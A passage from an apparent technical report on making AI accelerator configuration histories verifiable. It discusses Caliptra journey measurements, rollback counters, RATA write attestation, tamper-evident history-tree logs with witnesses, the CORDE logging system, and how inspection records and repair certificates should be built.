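Caliptra's permanent code starts a small loader, which measures the main Caliptra firmware into the journey register before starting it. C therefore can't keep its measurement out of the register or remove it later. When B returns, the loader extends the register again, and B reports the register's true value because C can't affect how B behaves.

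The verifier checks these steps in order:

1. It checks the certificates that identify the chip.
2. It compares the loader's measurement with a known good value.
3. It confirms that the main firmware now running is a good version, since a bad version could lie about the register.
4. It replays the log, compares the result with the journey register and looks for C in the log.
5. It checks that the response contains its nonce.

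This argument requires the loader to stay the same throughout, and Caliptra enforces that. An update without a restart fails if it would change the loader or the owner's signing key.

The journeys of other components have weaker protection. Caliptra's firmware keeps them in ordinary working memory, and CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that a malicious version of the firmware could have altered them while it ran. If the log shows that C ran as Caliptra's own firmware, the verifier should also stop relying on the other components' journeys from that period.

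Caliptra also depends on the rest of the chip to report changes. It updates a component's journey measurement when it receives a call indicating that the component's state has changed. If the accelerator's main firmware could load C without making that call, the journey measurement would stay at 320. The specification lists false measurements from the rest of the chip as a threat but leaves the entry for countermeasures empty. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by routing all firmware through Caliptra for approval, which a newer mode of the design supports.

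### What a power cycle erases

During a warm reset, the chip keeps its power, and Caliptra skips key generation and firmware loading because it already has its keys and firmware. The specification defines the journey as running from the last cold start, so a warm reset shouldn't clear it. Caliptra keeps no working state through a cold reset, so the journey and the reboot counters start again.

An owner could use this to hide a change. Suppose the owner loads C on 6 July without a restart, then saves B to permanent storage and switches the server off and on again on 10 July. On 1 August the current measurement is 320, the journey measurement is 320 and the reboot counter is 0. Nothing in Caliptra's response distinguishes this server from one that ran B all month and restarted once.

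The TPM still counted the restart, so this case matches the extra restart in the earlier table. The verifier can tell that the server restarted in July and that the log doesn't explain why. It can't recover C unless someone collected a signed journey between 6 and 10 July and stored it where the restart couldn't erase it.

For this reason, the verifier should store the quotes outside the server and require one immediately before every planned shutdown. The configuration history then becomes a list of sequences of configurations, one for each period between cold starts. For this server it might read "A to B", "B", "B to C" and "B". If the owner skips the quote before a shutdown, the verifier has no evidence for the time since the previous quote. Crashes give no warning, so even an honest owner will leave some gaps. A crash would leave at most about a day uncovered with daily quotes, but could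 leave most of a month uncovered with monthly ones.

The combination has a weak point if the server can cut power to one accelerator while the host stays on, because that would clear the accelerator's journey without raising the host's reset count. The verifier would then need a restart count from the accelerator or a record from whatever controls its power.

Journey measurements can also cause trouble for honest owners. Caliptra can derive keys from a component's journey, which an owner can use to lock stored secrets. In the specification's example, a processor updates from A to B to C without restarting, and the keys reflect all three versions. After a power cycle, the journey is just C, so Caliptra derives a different key and the secrets stay locked. To avoid this, the owner has to use Caliptra to find out before the shutdown which key it will derive afterwards, and lock the secrets again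 with that key. An owner who finds this too cumbersome might prefer a configuration that leaves the journey out.

### Counters that can't go down

Some evidence survives a power cycle. An anti-rollback counter is stored in fuses, tiny links that a chip can change but not change back. Each firmware image carries a signed security version number. If that number is lower than the fuse counter, Caliptra will not start the image, even if the signature is valid.

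The counter mainly keeps out old versions with known security holes. Without it, an attacker could install a two-year-old version with a valid manufacturer signature and exploit a hole that newer versions fix.

How much the counter shows about July depends on its value and the security versions. Suppose C is Caliptra firmware with security version 4, B has security version 3, and the counter is at 3.

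- If someone raises the counter to 4 while C is installed, B won't start again. The owner can't restore the June state, and the change is permanent.
- If nobody raises it, both versions run, and the counter stays at 3 throughout.
- If B and C have the same security version, the counter can't distinguish them.

If the protection was on and worked, an older version with number 2 wouldn't start, so the verifier could rule it out for the whole period, including the time between quotes, which the quotes themselves can't cover. But the counter only sets a minimum version, so it can't show how often the owner moved between the versions it allows.

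Manufacturers have reason to raise the counter only occasionally. Caliptra requires each fuse bank to support at least 64 steps, and CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to use them sparingly. A manufacturer that used one step a month could run out in a little over five years. Cloud companies also want the option to return to the previous version when an update causes problems, and the design deliberately allows this.

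A chip maker can disable Caliptra's anti-rollback protection, for instance because another chip on the board does that job. Caliptra includes this setting in its measurements, so the verifier can see it. The certificate for the loader also includes the fuse counter and the firmware's security version. If the fuse counter was 3 in March and 4 in September, someone raised it in between, and the owner can't undo that by restarting. These counters cover only Caliptra's own firmware, so other firmware on the accelerator would need its own counters.

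### Catching a change in running memory

The methods described so far depend on a program measuring new firmware when it loads. Malware might instead rewrite a program already in memory, then restore the original before the next check. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the example of electricity meters. Someone changes the software so that it reports false readings for most of the billing period, then restores the correct software just before the scheduled check.

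They first calculate whether a device could solve this by checking itself constantly. On a typical small microcontroller running at 8 MHz, hashing 4 kilobytes of program memory takes about 3.6 million processor cycles, or roughly half a second. Suppose the fastest malware needs 1 million cycles to get in, act and remove itself. The device would have to start a new check before 1 million cycles of normal work had passed, so the share of time left for normal work would be less than

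1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 21.7%

The device would spend almost 80% of its time checking itself. The 1 million cycles are also an assumption, and real malware might need far fewer, for example if it only has to switch one output on or off.

A solution called RATA adds a small circuit to the chip. Whenever the processor or another part of the chip writes to program memory, the circuit records the write in a protected field. Software can read this field but can't change it, and any attempt to do so resets the device. The field is part of the memory that the device hashes for its report, so a false value would make the report fail the check.

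One of the two designs needs a reliable clock on the device that software can't set. The circuit copies the time into the field at every write. If the last authorised update was on 12 April, the verifier expects the field to contain a time on that date. After the July change, program memory is exactly as it was in June, but the field contains a time on 10 July.

The other design uses the verifier's challenges instead of a clock. Suppose the verifier numbers them, the device last recorded challenge 501, and nobody has written to program memory since. The field still holds 501 when challenges 502 and 503 arrive. In July the owner loads C and then puts B back. When challenge 504 arrives on 1 August, the circuit has detected a write, so it copies 504 into the field before the device prepares its answer. The verifier sees 504 instead of 501 and concludes that something changed after the previous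 successful check, but it can't tell on which day.

This second design works only if the device can confirm that challenges come from the verifier. Otherwise, malware could make its change and then send the device a fake challenge with the number 501, and the field would look untouched. For the same reason, the verifier must never reuse a number.

The circuit needs little extra hardware. The version with a clock uses 1.4% more logic and 1.4% more registers than the unmodified processor, and the version without one uses 3.8% more logic and 4.8% more registers. The circuit can also make checks faster, because if the field shows that nothing has changed, the device can hash only those 32 bytes instead of the whole program memory. For 4 kilobytes of memory, this cuts the work to about a tenth, and the saving grows with the size of the memory. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also used a model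 checker, a program that examines every possible state of a design, to confirm that the circuit follows its rules. Their proof does not cover attackers who tamper with the hardware itself, which an owner with physical possession might do.

RATA records only the latest write. If the owner changed the firmware in July and again in August, the September report would show only the August write. Restarts also update this record, so the verifier has to compare it with a list of known restarts. Stored monthly reports would show in which months a write or restart occurred, but not how many there were or which firmware versions were involved. A journey measurement could supply the versions.

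The method can also show that all the accelerators in a server were unmodified at the same time. If the verifier checked them one after another, an owner might move modified firmware from an accelerator that was about to be checked to one that had already passed. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues show how to rule this out for a group of devices by comparing the latest write time in any of the reports with the time at which the verifier sent its first request. If the latest write on any of eight devices was on 3 August and the first request went out at 9:00 on 1 September, all eight were unmodified throughout the period between. The devices don't need synchronised clocks for this.

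### Would it work on an accelerator?

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built RATA for some of the smallest computers in use, with 1–16 MHz processors and about 64 kilobytes of memory. Their main version runs on the MSP430, a low-power microcontroller from Texas Instruments. They also implemented it on Sancus, a research design that relies more on hardware, and think the idea could work on other systems.

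An accelerator would be a much harder case. RATA assumes that programs sit in a fixed area of memory, that this area rarely changes, and that the processor can't run anything stored elsewhere. A GPU regularly receives new programs and stores them in the same large memory as its data, so a field that recorded every write to that memory would change constantly and reveal very little. The approach seems more realistic for the small controllers inside an accelerator, whose firmware changes only a few times a year. Caliptra is meant for accelerators, but it records firmware when the chip loads it, not later writes to memory.

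### Changes that leave the code alone

RATA also does not cover data memory, where a program keeps its working values. An attacker who changes those values can change what the program does without changing its code or the code's hash. In one common type of attack, the attacker overwrites the addresses that determine which instruction comes next, so the device runs fragments of its own approved code in a harmful order.

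Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code, which can expose this kind of attack. It still needs ordinary attestation to prove that nobody has removed the instructions that do the recording. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues combined RATA with one such system and found that these repeated checks then took much less computation. They tested this on the same kind of microcontroller. Following every step of an accelerator that runs thousands of operations in parallel would be a very different task.

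The server's owner might therefore not need to load C at all. Suppose firmware B has a flaw that lets the host alter the firmware's working memory. In July the owner uses the flaw to switch off a usage limit for four days. The current and journey measurements still show only B, the reset count doesn't rise, and a record of writes to program memory would show no new entry. The accelerator's model weights are also in data memory, so a measurement taken when they were loaded wouldn't reveal a later change.

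A cold restart would normally clear such changes, because working memory loses its contents without power. A verifier could therefore limit how long they last by requiring a cold restart every week, as long as it collects a signed journey before each restart. The verifier still wouldn't learn whether anyone had made such a change during the week.

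## How can readers tell that a log has been rewritten or cut?

The quotes, restart counts and journey measurements collected since March are useful in September only if nobody has altered or removed them. A hash chain protects them only up to the last hash held by an outside party, because the owner can change any later entries and recompute their hashes.

A regulator could collect the newest hash every day, but would need a lot of data to check it. The regulator would need every entry added since yesterday to confirm that today's chain extends yesterday's, and every entry added after an old entry to confirm that the old entry is still there. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a chain of 80 million events, checking one randomly chosen event takes 40 million hashes on average.

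A log shared by many servers might hold that many entries, though one server's configuration changes would never reach that number. If a company runs 10,000 servers and logs a signed report every day from each host and each of its eight accelerators, the log grows by 90,000 entries a day, or about 33 million a year. A customer who rents one server wants to check that server's entries without downloading everyone else's, and the company may not want to reveal the other entries.

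### A tree of eight entries

Crosby and Wallach's history tree solves this problem. It is a version of Ralph Merkle's 1979 Merkle tree that can grow as new entries arrive. Suppose for now that the owner logs both July changes, so that the server's log has eight entries by 1 September.

| Entry | Event | Hash of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | March inspection | a |
| 2 | April firmware update, A to B | b |
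| 3 | May operating system patch | c |
| 4 | June board replacement | d |
| 5 | 6 July, firmware B to C | e |
| 6 | 10 July, firmware C to B | f |
| 7 | August fine-tuning | g |
| 8 | September inspection | h |

The log combines neighbouring hashes in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains:

- ab = H(a ‖ b), cd = H(c ‖ d), ef = H(e ‖ f), gh = H(g ‖ h)
- abcd = H(ab ‖ cd), efgh = H(ef ‖ gh)
- root = H(abcd ‖ efgh)

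The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is the log head. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies almost the same tree. It requires adding one prefix to an entry before hashing it and a different prefix to a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the verifier has entry 5 and the current head. The operator supplies three hashes, f, gh and abcd, and the verifier does the rest:

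1. Hash entry 5 to get e.
2. Hash e with f to get ef.
3. Hash ef with gh to get efgh.
4. Hash abcd with efgh and compare the result with the root in the signed head.

If they match, entry 5 is in the log at that position and with exactly that content. The verifier doesn't need to see any of the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the verifier kept the head from 31 July, when the log had six entries and its root was H(abcd ‖ ef). The operator supplies abcd, ef and gh:

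1. Hash abcd with ef and compare the result with the July root.
2. Hash ef with gh to get efgh.
3. Hash abcd with efgh and compare the result with the September root.

The same abcd and ef have to produce both roots. If the owner had rewritten the June entry in August, d would have changed, and so would cd and abcd. The new abcd would fit the September root but not the July one. To satisfy both checks, the owner would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

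An inclusion proof needs about one hash per level of the tree, so doubling the size of the log adds one hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the number of hashes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries. With 32-byte hashes, a proof in a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and one in the company's log of 33 million entries needs 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash, according to the bound that Laurie and colleagues give.

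Crosby and Wallach's prototype produces longer proofs because they also include a path to the newest entry, but it needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, while the company's 33 million entries a year average about one a second.

### Proving that a list is complete

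An inclusion proof shows that an entry is present, but the verifier may also want to know that no other entry about the same server exists. A plain history tree has no short proof of that. Hicks (2023) notes in *SoK* that the proof needed to look up a specific item in such a tree grows in proportion to the log. Other trees sort their entries by name, which makes lookups efficient but makes it inefficient to prove that the log has only grown.

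Crosby and Wallach solve this by putting labels in the tree. Suppose every firmware change carries a flag, and each hash higher in the tree carries a flag if anything below it does. The flags are part of the hashed data. When the verifier asks for all firmware changes, the operator returns entries 2, 5 and 6, and only the hashes of branches cd and gh, which have no flags. To leave out entry 5, the operator would have to return e either with its flag, which would reveal the omission, or without it, in which case the hashes would no longer produce the signed root.

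The same method lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule, such as "routine restarts after two years", and prove that it deleted nothing else. But the method requires entries to have correct labels when they enter the log, and Crosby and Wallach trust the submitters to supply them. An owner who submits its own entries could leave the flag off a firmware change, so the verifier would have to check a sample of unflagged entries too. The operator also has to choose the set of labels when it creates the log.

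### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency uses such trees to oversee certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a statement signed by one of these authorities. A careless, hacked or dishonest authority might issue a certificate for a website to the wrong person, and the website's real owner might never find out.

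Under the scheme, certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, which is in effect the operator's promise to add the certificate to the log's tree. Browsers can refuse certificates that come without this timestamp. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. If a certificate is later missing from the tree, the signed timestamp is evidence that the operator broke the promise.

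The logs make it hard to use a bad certificate secretly, which is also the aim of a configuration history. They don't prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate. Hicks cites a proof that honest logs have some protection too, because nobody can fabricate evidence that they broke a promise. But Hicks also reviews research in which publishing data did little for accountability because nobody had the time to examine it or the power to impose sanctions.

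### Two logs that both pass every check

A tree can be valid without being the newest or the only one. In a rollback, the operator presents an old version of the log as current. On 1 September, the owner could show a new inspector the head from 30 June, with four entries, and the signature and every proof would be valid. A verifier who holds the July head would notice that the log had shrunk, but the new inspector would have nothing to compare it with.

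In a split view, the operator maintains different logs for different readers. For example, the owner might show a customer all eight entries and the regulator a tree without the two from July. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, point out that an operator can always do this if readers communicate only with the operator. Each log is internally consistent, so each reader's inclusion and consistency proofs succeed. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues say that readers have to treat each certificate log as a trusted third party until some other mechanism addresses this problem. Fasllija, in *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems*, refers to documented split-view incidents in certificate logs.

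The people who write to the log can also be deceived. A technician might log the June repair and receive a valid inclusion proof, while the regulator reads a different tree that omits the repair.

A split view, in which the operator shows different logs to different readers, is hard to maintain. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that a reader who has stored one false head will demand that every later head extend it, so the operator has to maintain the false log forever. Two readers who were shown different logs can expose the split view by comparing heads once. Because the operator signed both heads, its only excuse would be that someone else had taken over the log.

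### Four remedies and whom they require readers to trust

| Remedy | Main cost | Whom or what readers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Readers exchange heads | Separate channels between readers; detection comes late | At least one honest reader who compares heads from each version |
| Witnesses sign heads | Several independent organisations must stay online | Enough of the witnesses |
| Replicated ledger in protected hardware | Several attested machines; the log can end if too many fail | The chip vendors, the ledger's code and the hardware's resistance to its operator |
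| Heads on a blockchain | Delay, limited capacity and extra software | An honest majority in the blockchain's network |

The first remedy, often called gossip, needs very little data because a head is small. Readers can send each other heads over a separate channel or attach them to messages they already exchange. Apple's Messages app, for example, puts hashes from its log of encryption keys into a small share of users' encrypted messages. Fasllija also describes a method for a reader who has no one to compare heads with. The reader asks the operator for the head twice, once under its own name and once anonymously, and the operator can't tailor its second answer to the reader if it can't tell who is asking.

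In 2020 Meiklejohn and colleagues repeated an assessment that almost nobody had deployed gossip, and attributed this partly to the changes it would require to internet infrastructure. A regulator, a customer and an inspector could instead email each other their log heads once a week. But they would discover a split view only after it had happened, and a reader whom the owner had persuaded to stay silent would be no help.

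*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies how witnesses check a log before readers rely on it. A witness stores only the latest head it has signed for each log. When the log grows, the operator sends the new head and a consistency proof from the previous one. If the proof is correct, the witness saves the new head and returns a signature with a timestamp. Readers accept only heads with enough witness signatures.

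Suppose a witness signs the six-entry head on 10 July. The owner later removes both July entries and adds the August and September entries, which again makes six. The witness already has a six-entry head with a different root, so it refuses to sign. If the owner instead pads the log to eight entries, the consistency proof from the July head fails. The witness may keep the rejected request as possible evidence of misconduct. The witness sees only hashes, so the owner can't object that the check reveals trade secrets.

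Fasllija describes Parakeet, the design behind WhatsApp's log of encryption keys, which uses 3f + 1 witnesses to tolerate f faulty ones and requires 2f + 1 of them to sign each head. If f is 1, there are four witnesses and each head needs three signatures. Two conflicting heads would need six signatures, but the witnesses can produce at most five, because the three honest ones sign only one head each and the dishonest one can sign both. If two of the four witnesses are offline, the log can't get a valid new head.

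Meiklejohn and colleagues let each reader choose which witnesses to require, so two readers with no witnesses in common could still see different logs. Readers could also get an outdated head, and the witness specification leaves open how to ensure the people who monitor a log see its newest version. A regulator can reduce the risk by requiring a recent signature from the same witnesses the customer uses, because a witness that has signed a newer head won't sign the old one again.

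The third remedy moves the log into trusted execution environments, the hardware-protected areas described earlier. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) and Nimble both do this. Their code keeps the latest state where the operator can't replace it with an older one, and copies it to several machines. A new machine has to pass attestation before it receives the state. Readers no longer depend on each other or on witnesses, but the hardware has to withstand attacks by whoever physically holds it. An operator could also run two logs, since each is consistent only within itself.

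A public blockchain can hold the log heads, so that everyone can see the same sequence. Fasllija warns of high latency and limited throughput, though neither would matter much if the owner published one head a day. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) combines this approach with protected hardware in a ledger that one organisation runs, and aims to produce evidence when that organisation refuses an entry. Readers still need to agree in advance where on the blockchain to look, or the owner could publish two series of heads.

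Witnesses seem the best fit for the example server. The log changes rarely, and the regulator, the customer and an independent laboratory already have reasons not to trust the owner. Each could run a witness without reading the log's contents.

### When was an entry made?

A dishonest timestamping service could sign an entry with an earlier time. Linked timestamping makes this detectable by fixing each entry's place among entries from other people. Crosby and Wallach explain how a history tree can be used for this. At the end of each round, say a week, the operator publishes the log head in something many people will keep copies of, such as a newspaper. A proof that connects an entry to two successive published heads shows that the entry was added to the log between them.

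Suppose the inspector skipped the March visit, wrote the report in August and dated it 1 March. The head printed in the newspaper on 7 March doesn't cover that report, and nobody can change the newspaper now. The report can enter the log only in an August round, so its date looks false. An inspector who submitted the March report on time and kept the proof could prove that the report existed by 7 March, even if the operator no longer cooperates.

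The published head shows the latest date the report could have been written. To show the earliest, the inspector can copy the previous published head into the report before signing it. Like a nonce, that hash shows that the signed report is no older than the newspaper that printed it. Without it, the inspector could have written the report in February and submitted it in March.

None of this proves that the inspection took place. An inspector could write a false report on 1 March without visiting the site and still get a valid timestamp. An inspector could also log the hashes of two reports, one that finds the seals intact and one that finds them broken, and later reveal whichever is more convenient. Numbering every planned inspection and accepting only one report for each number makes this second trick harder.

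### Binding a machine to one log

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* addresses a problem similar to the technician's. It introduces CORDE, a system for AI agents that handle private data in a protected virtual machine. An agent may need to send some of that data outside, for example in a web search. CORDE allows this only after recording the exact data, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. The log runs on CCF in a separate protected environment.

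The service provider could run two logs, have the agent write to one and show the user the other. Both would pass attestation because both would run the approved software. CORDE prevents this as follows:

1. When the log starts, it generates a new key pair inside the protected hardware. The public key identifies this particular log.
2. The agent's service receives this public key and the log's expected measurement when it starts, and can't switch to another log while it runs.
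3. Before sending any data, the user checks through attestation that the service runs the expected software and reports the expected log key.
4. To read the log, the user sends a nonce. The log returns a signed answer with that nonce and the number of the user's latest record, say 212.
5. The user checks that records 1 to 212 are all present and that their signatures lead back to the same key.

If the log fails and the provider starts a new one, the new log has a different key, so it can't pass as the old one. The user gets an error instead of a shortened history.

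CORDE increased the average task time by only 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, and three log machines together handled about 880 records a second. The percentage is low partly because the language model took up nearly all of the time, so a faster model that made just as many outside requests would show a larger percentage. The agent ran each task once with CORDE and once without, and completed only 13% of the tasks in each case. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated apps matched a record.

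CORDE assumes that the protected hardware works, that its vendors attest honestly, and that the operator can't copy or roll back the log's state inside the hardware. Someone also has to review the software and publish the right log key. CORDE further assumes that the provider may look at private data if nobody can notice, but avoids leaving visible evidence because it wants to keep its users' trust. An owner hiding a violation from a treaty inspector, however, might accept an unexplained error rather than leave a record of the violation.

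Several parts would also work for configuration changes. On 1 March, the verifier could note which log key each accelerator reports and later reject records from any other log. Numbering each device's records would reveal whether any were missing. The rule "record first, then disclose" could become "record first, then load the firmware". The 43-millisecond delay would hardly matter during an update that takes minutes.

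CORDE controls what software inside a virtual machine sends out, but an accelerator's firmware loads outside that machine's control. A different component, such as Caliptra, would therefore need to check for the log's confirmation before approving new firmware. Strict enforcement would also block urgent security patches whenever the log was unavailable, so the owner would need an emergency procedure that records the change afterwards.

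### A deleted entry and a missing one

Suppose the owner logged both July changes and deleted them later. If the verifier or a witness has a head from after 10 July, the owner can't produce a valid consistency proof. The verifier then knows that someone rewrote the log, but it can't recover the entries from a hash. It needs either a copy from someone else or a guess it can test, as with the journey measurement.

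This works only if the head leaves the owner's control in time. If the owner sends heads on the first of each month, it can log the changes on 6 and 10 July, delete them on 20 July and send a head computed without them on 1 August. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting head to auditors immediately. A signed promise like the one in Certificate Transparency would help too, but only if someone other than the owner keeps it.

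An owner who never submitted the July changes can hide them much more easily, because the tree is valid, the witnesses sign every head and all readers see the same log. Certificate Transparency deals with missing entries by making unlogged certificates useless, and an accelerator could treat firmware the same way. The witness specification lets a device check an inclusion proof offline, so the accelerator could require one with each update and refuse to load C without it.

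The proof would have to cover the particular update, not only the firmware version. Otherwise the owner could log C once, openly, on a test machine and reuse that proof on the production server in July. CORDE allows only one disclosure per confirmed record. An accelerator could enforce the same limit by generating a fresh number for each update and accepting only a log entry that contains both that number and the accelerator's identity.

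Without accelerators that enforce this, the verifier has to compare the log with evidence the owner doesn't write. In the example, the TPM counted a restart in July that the log doesn't mention, and an accelerator with a journey measurement would report 887 instead of 240. This comparison fails if the log omits a whole device the verifier doesn't know about, or if a compromised machine produces both the evidence and the log.

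The verifier can also require an entry every day, even if nothing has changed. An owner who switches off reporting from 6 to 10 July then leaves a gap of known length. A network failure would leave the same gap, so the verifier would need a rule for how many missed days lead to an inspection.

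## How are repairs, replaced parts and inspections recorded?

Missing log entries may prompt a site visit, where an inspector can check things that chips don't report. A chip's quote doesn't show that a technician opened the case, or that somebody attached an extra wire to a board while it was open. But if the only record of the visit is a ticked form, it will be weak evidence months later, because the owner can dispute the form and the inspector may not remember the details.

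### What a sound inspection record contains

On 1 March, the inspector must establish which machine this is, what state it is in and when the visit took place. Six fields in the inspection record cover most of this.

| Field | Contents | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's signature | A signature over the whole record, from a key the owner never holds | The owner writing or rewriting the record |
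| Device identity | Certificates of the host's TPM and the eight accelerators, with slots and printed serial numbers | Passing off one server's record as another's |
| Quote taken during the visit | Signed measurements containing the inspector's nonce | Presenting an old or invented account of the software |
| Seals and photographs | Each seal's number and position, and hashes of close-up photographs | Swapping a broken seal for a similar one |
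| Findings | What the inspector checked, what the inspector left out, and anything unusual | Treating an unchecked part as a passed one |
| Independent timestamp | An outside service's signature over the record's hash and the time | Backdating |

An inspection record should state what the inspector did not examine. If the inspector opened the case but left the heat sinks in place, for example, the record should note that nobody looked at the chips underneath. The owner's representative can also sign the record and add objections, so that the two sides discover any disagreement, such as one about a scratched seal, early rather than months later.

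The fields should also depend on each other, so that nobody can combine photographs from one visit with a quote from another. One way to do this is as follows:

1. The inspector photographs the seals and serial numbers and hashes the photographs.
2. The inspector hashes those values together with a fresh random number. The result is the nonce.
3. The host and the accelerators sign quotes that contain the nonce.
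4. The inspector adds the random number and the findings, signs everything and sends the record's hash to the time-stamping service.

The quotes can't be older than the photographs, because the nonce depends on the photographs. Sokolov used the same method to tie an AI agent's action to a report on its platform. The method doesn't prove that the quotes came from the server in the photographs, since the owner could pass the nonce over the network to a clean server in another room. The inspector could make this harder by disconnecting the server from the network and reading the quotes through a directly attached laptop. That interrupts the server's work, so an owner might accept it for a few machines but not for thousands.

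Photographs can reveal trade secrets, so the owner could keep the images while the inspector keeps only their hashes. In September, the owner would have to produce images that match the hashes. If the owner claimed to have lost them, the inspector would have no picture to compare the seals with.

### The June board

The inspector's list of serial numbers shows what was in the server in March, but not whether those were the parts the manufacturer installed. A platform certificate, which is a signed description of a machine as it left the factory, can provide a baseline for comparison. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) requires the certificate to name the manufacturer, model and version and to identify the machine's TPM. The machine's serial number and parts list are optional, so a buyer who wants to use the certificate in a configuration history should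 ask for both.

Whoever changes the machine later can issue a delta platform certificate. It lists only the differences and names the earlier certificate that it amends, so the certificates form a chain. In simplified form, the June repair might produce this one:

- **Amends:** the server's factory certificate
- **Removed:** accelerator board, serial number 0417
- **Added:** accelerator board, serial number 2286
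- **Issued and signed by:** the repair company

The verifier checks the signature, applies the changes to the factory list and compares the result with the machine. It should also ask the new board for a signed report, because anyone can print a label with a matching serial number and an owner can alter the software that reads the numbers. The 2020 profile lets an entry in the parts list refer to the part's own platform certificate, which could help connect the serial number to the board's key. If the accelerator has no such certificate, the technician can record the device identity certificates of the old and new boards side by side. If the old board still works, it should also sign a last quote before the technician removes it.

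A delta certificate is suitable in June because the TPM is on the motherboard, which stays in the server. If the technician had replaced the TPM, the profile would not have allowed a delta certificate, and the manufacturer could have revoked the original. The server would then need a new platform certificate with a new TPM identity. The verifier would need a trustworthy record of the repair to know that both certificates describe the same server.

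A careless or dishonest technician could also sign a false certificate, even though the 2020 profile requires the issuer to verify that it describes the changes correctly. According to the Trusted Computing Group, which published version 2.1 in January 2026, any entity can issue a platform certificate, and the verifier decides which issuers to trust. A regulator might accept deltas from an accredited repair company and reject those signed by the owner's own staff. The owner would then have to spend extra time and money whenever a board fails.

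NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) describes a prototype that checks machines against such certificates. Manufacturers store signed descriptions in each device. The buyer checks the signatures and compares the descriptions with the actual parts before handing the device to a user, and can repeat the comparison while the device is in use. NIST and its partners, which included Dell, HP and Intel, started with laptops, then moved to servers and added monitoring for unauthorised part swaps and firmware changes. Some of the software was still a proof of concept, and NIST warned users to expect gaps. The project was designed mainly for buyers who worry about their suppliers. An inspector would have to run the comparison independently, because the buyer could change the results on its own monitoring system.

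Certificates for replacement parts can be forged, as has happened in aviation. An aircraft part normally comes with a release certificate in which an approved organisation confirms that the part is fit to use. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported that AOG Technics, a parts dealer in London, had supplied jet-engine parts with forged certificates. The organisations named on the certificates confirmed that they hadn't issued them. Digital signatures would make this kind of forgery much harder if buyers check them. But a dealer could still send a genuine certificate with the wrong part, so the board in slot 5 should also prove its identity with its own key.

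### Has anyone outside the company read the firmware?

Firmware that matches its reference value can still have flaws, so it helps if someone outside the company has looked for them. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, set up a programme for such reviews called SAFE (*Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement*, 2023). The manufacturer chooses a reviewer from an approved list and gives it access to the source code. The reviewer looks for weaknesses, the manufacturer fixes them, and the reviewer checks the fixes.

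There are three levels of review. Scope 1 covers the code and the design. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of the device that shouldn't trust each other. Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks, such as brief disturbances in the power supply that make a chip skip a check. Review companies have found problems at the third level too. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a test in which reviewers tried to bypass a device's secure boot by injecting faults into its main chip, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

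The short report at the end of the review is the part that is useful for a configuration history. The reviewer signs it, identifies the exact firmware by its hash and lists the vulnerabilities with severity scores. On 17 April the verifier could look up firmware B's hash and find out who reviewed it, how thoroughly, and which problems remained. If C's hash turned up in July and no report mentioned it, the verifier would have a good reason to ask what C was. A version number would be less reliable than a hash, because two different builds could carry the same number.

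The hash in a reviewer's short report might not be one that the accelerator measures. An H100's attestation report contains hashes of many separate components, while a reviewer might hash the whole firmware package. The verifier then needs a signed list that links the package to its components. According to Microsoft (2023), Intel planned an October 2023 demonstration of the full connection between attested measurements and short reports. AMD was among the first companies to try publishing a short report for a GPU, the MI300X.

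Kondziela and colleagues explain that a review only confirms that a reviewer followed a common process. It has no pass mark. The manufacturer decides whether to publish the report, but can't claim the programme's endorsement unless it does. It can also withhold findings that take a long time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. A report from April might therefore omit a serious flaw that the manufacturer and the reviewer already knew about, so the verifier should look up the hash again in July.

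The Open Compute Project tries to keep the reviewers independent. A committee approves them, gives new ones a one-year trial and can suspend them. A manufacturer can't control the company that reviews it. But a reviewer that depends on manufacturers to choose it may be reluctant to upset them.

The amount of work that goes into a review also matters. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on NCC Group's (2023) review of Caliptra, the open-source root of trust described earlier. They found one new problem while checking the fixes for the others. The developers had fixed all the reported findings by 13 October 2023. This was a serious review, but a few weeks of work can't rule out a well-hidden flaw, and every new firmware release needs another review.

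Since January 2026, reviewers have also been able to check devices against a common list of requirements, S.O.L.I.D. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes a company's review service, the list requires rollback protection and firmware measurements by a root of trust. If a device doesn't meet a requirement, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure. An inspector could use the reviewer's report to judge whether an accelerator's attestation is likely to be reliable.

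### Seals and cameras

A seal is a strip, wire or loop that should show damage if someone opens whatever it closes. An inspector records the seal's number and later compares the seal with earlier photographs. An attacker defeats a seal by opening it and then repairing or replacing it so well that an inspector doing the usual checks finds nothing.

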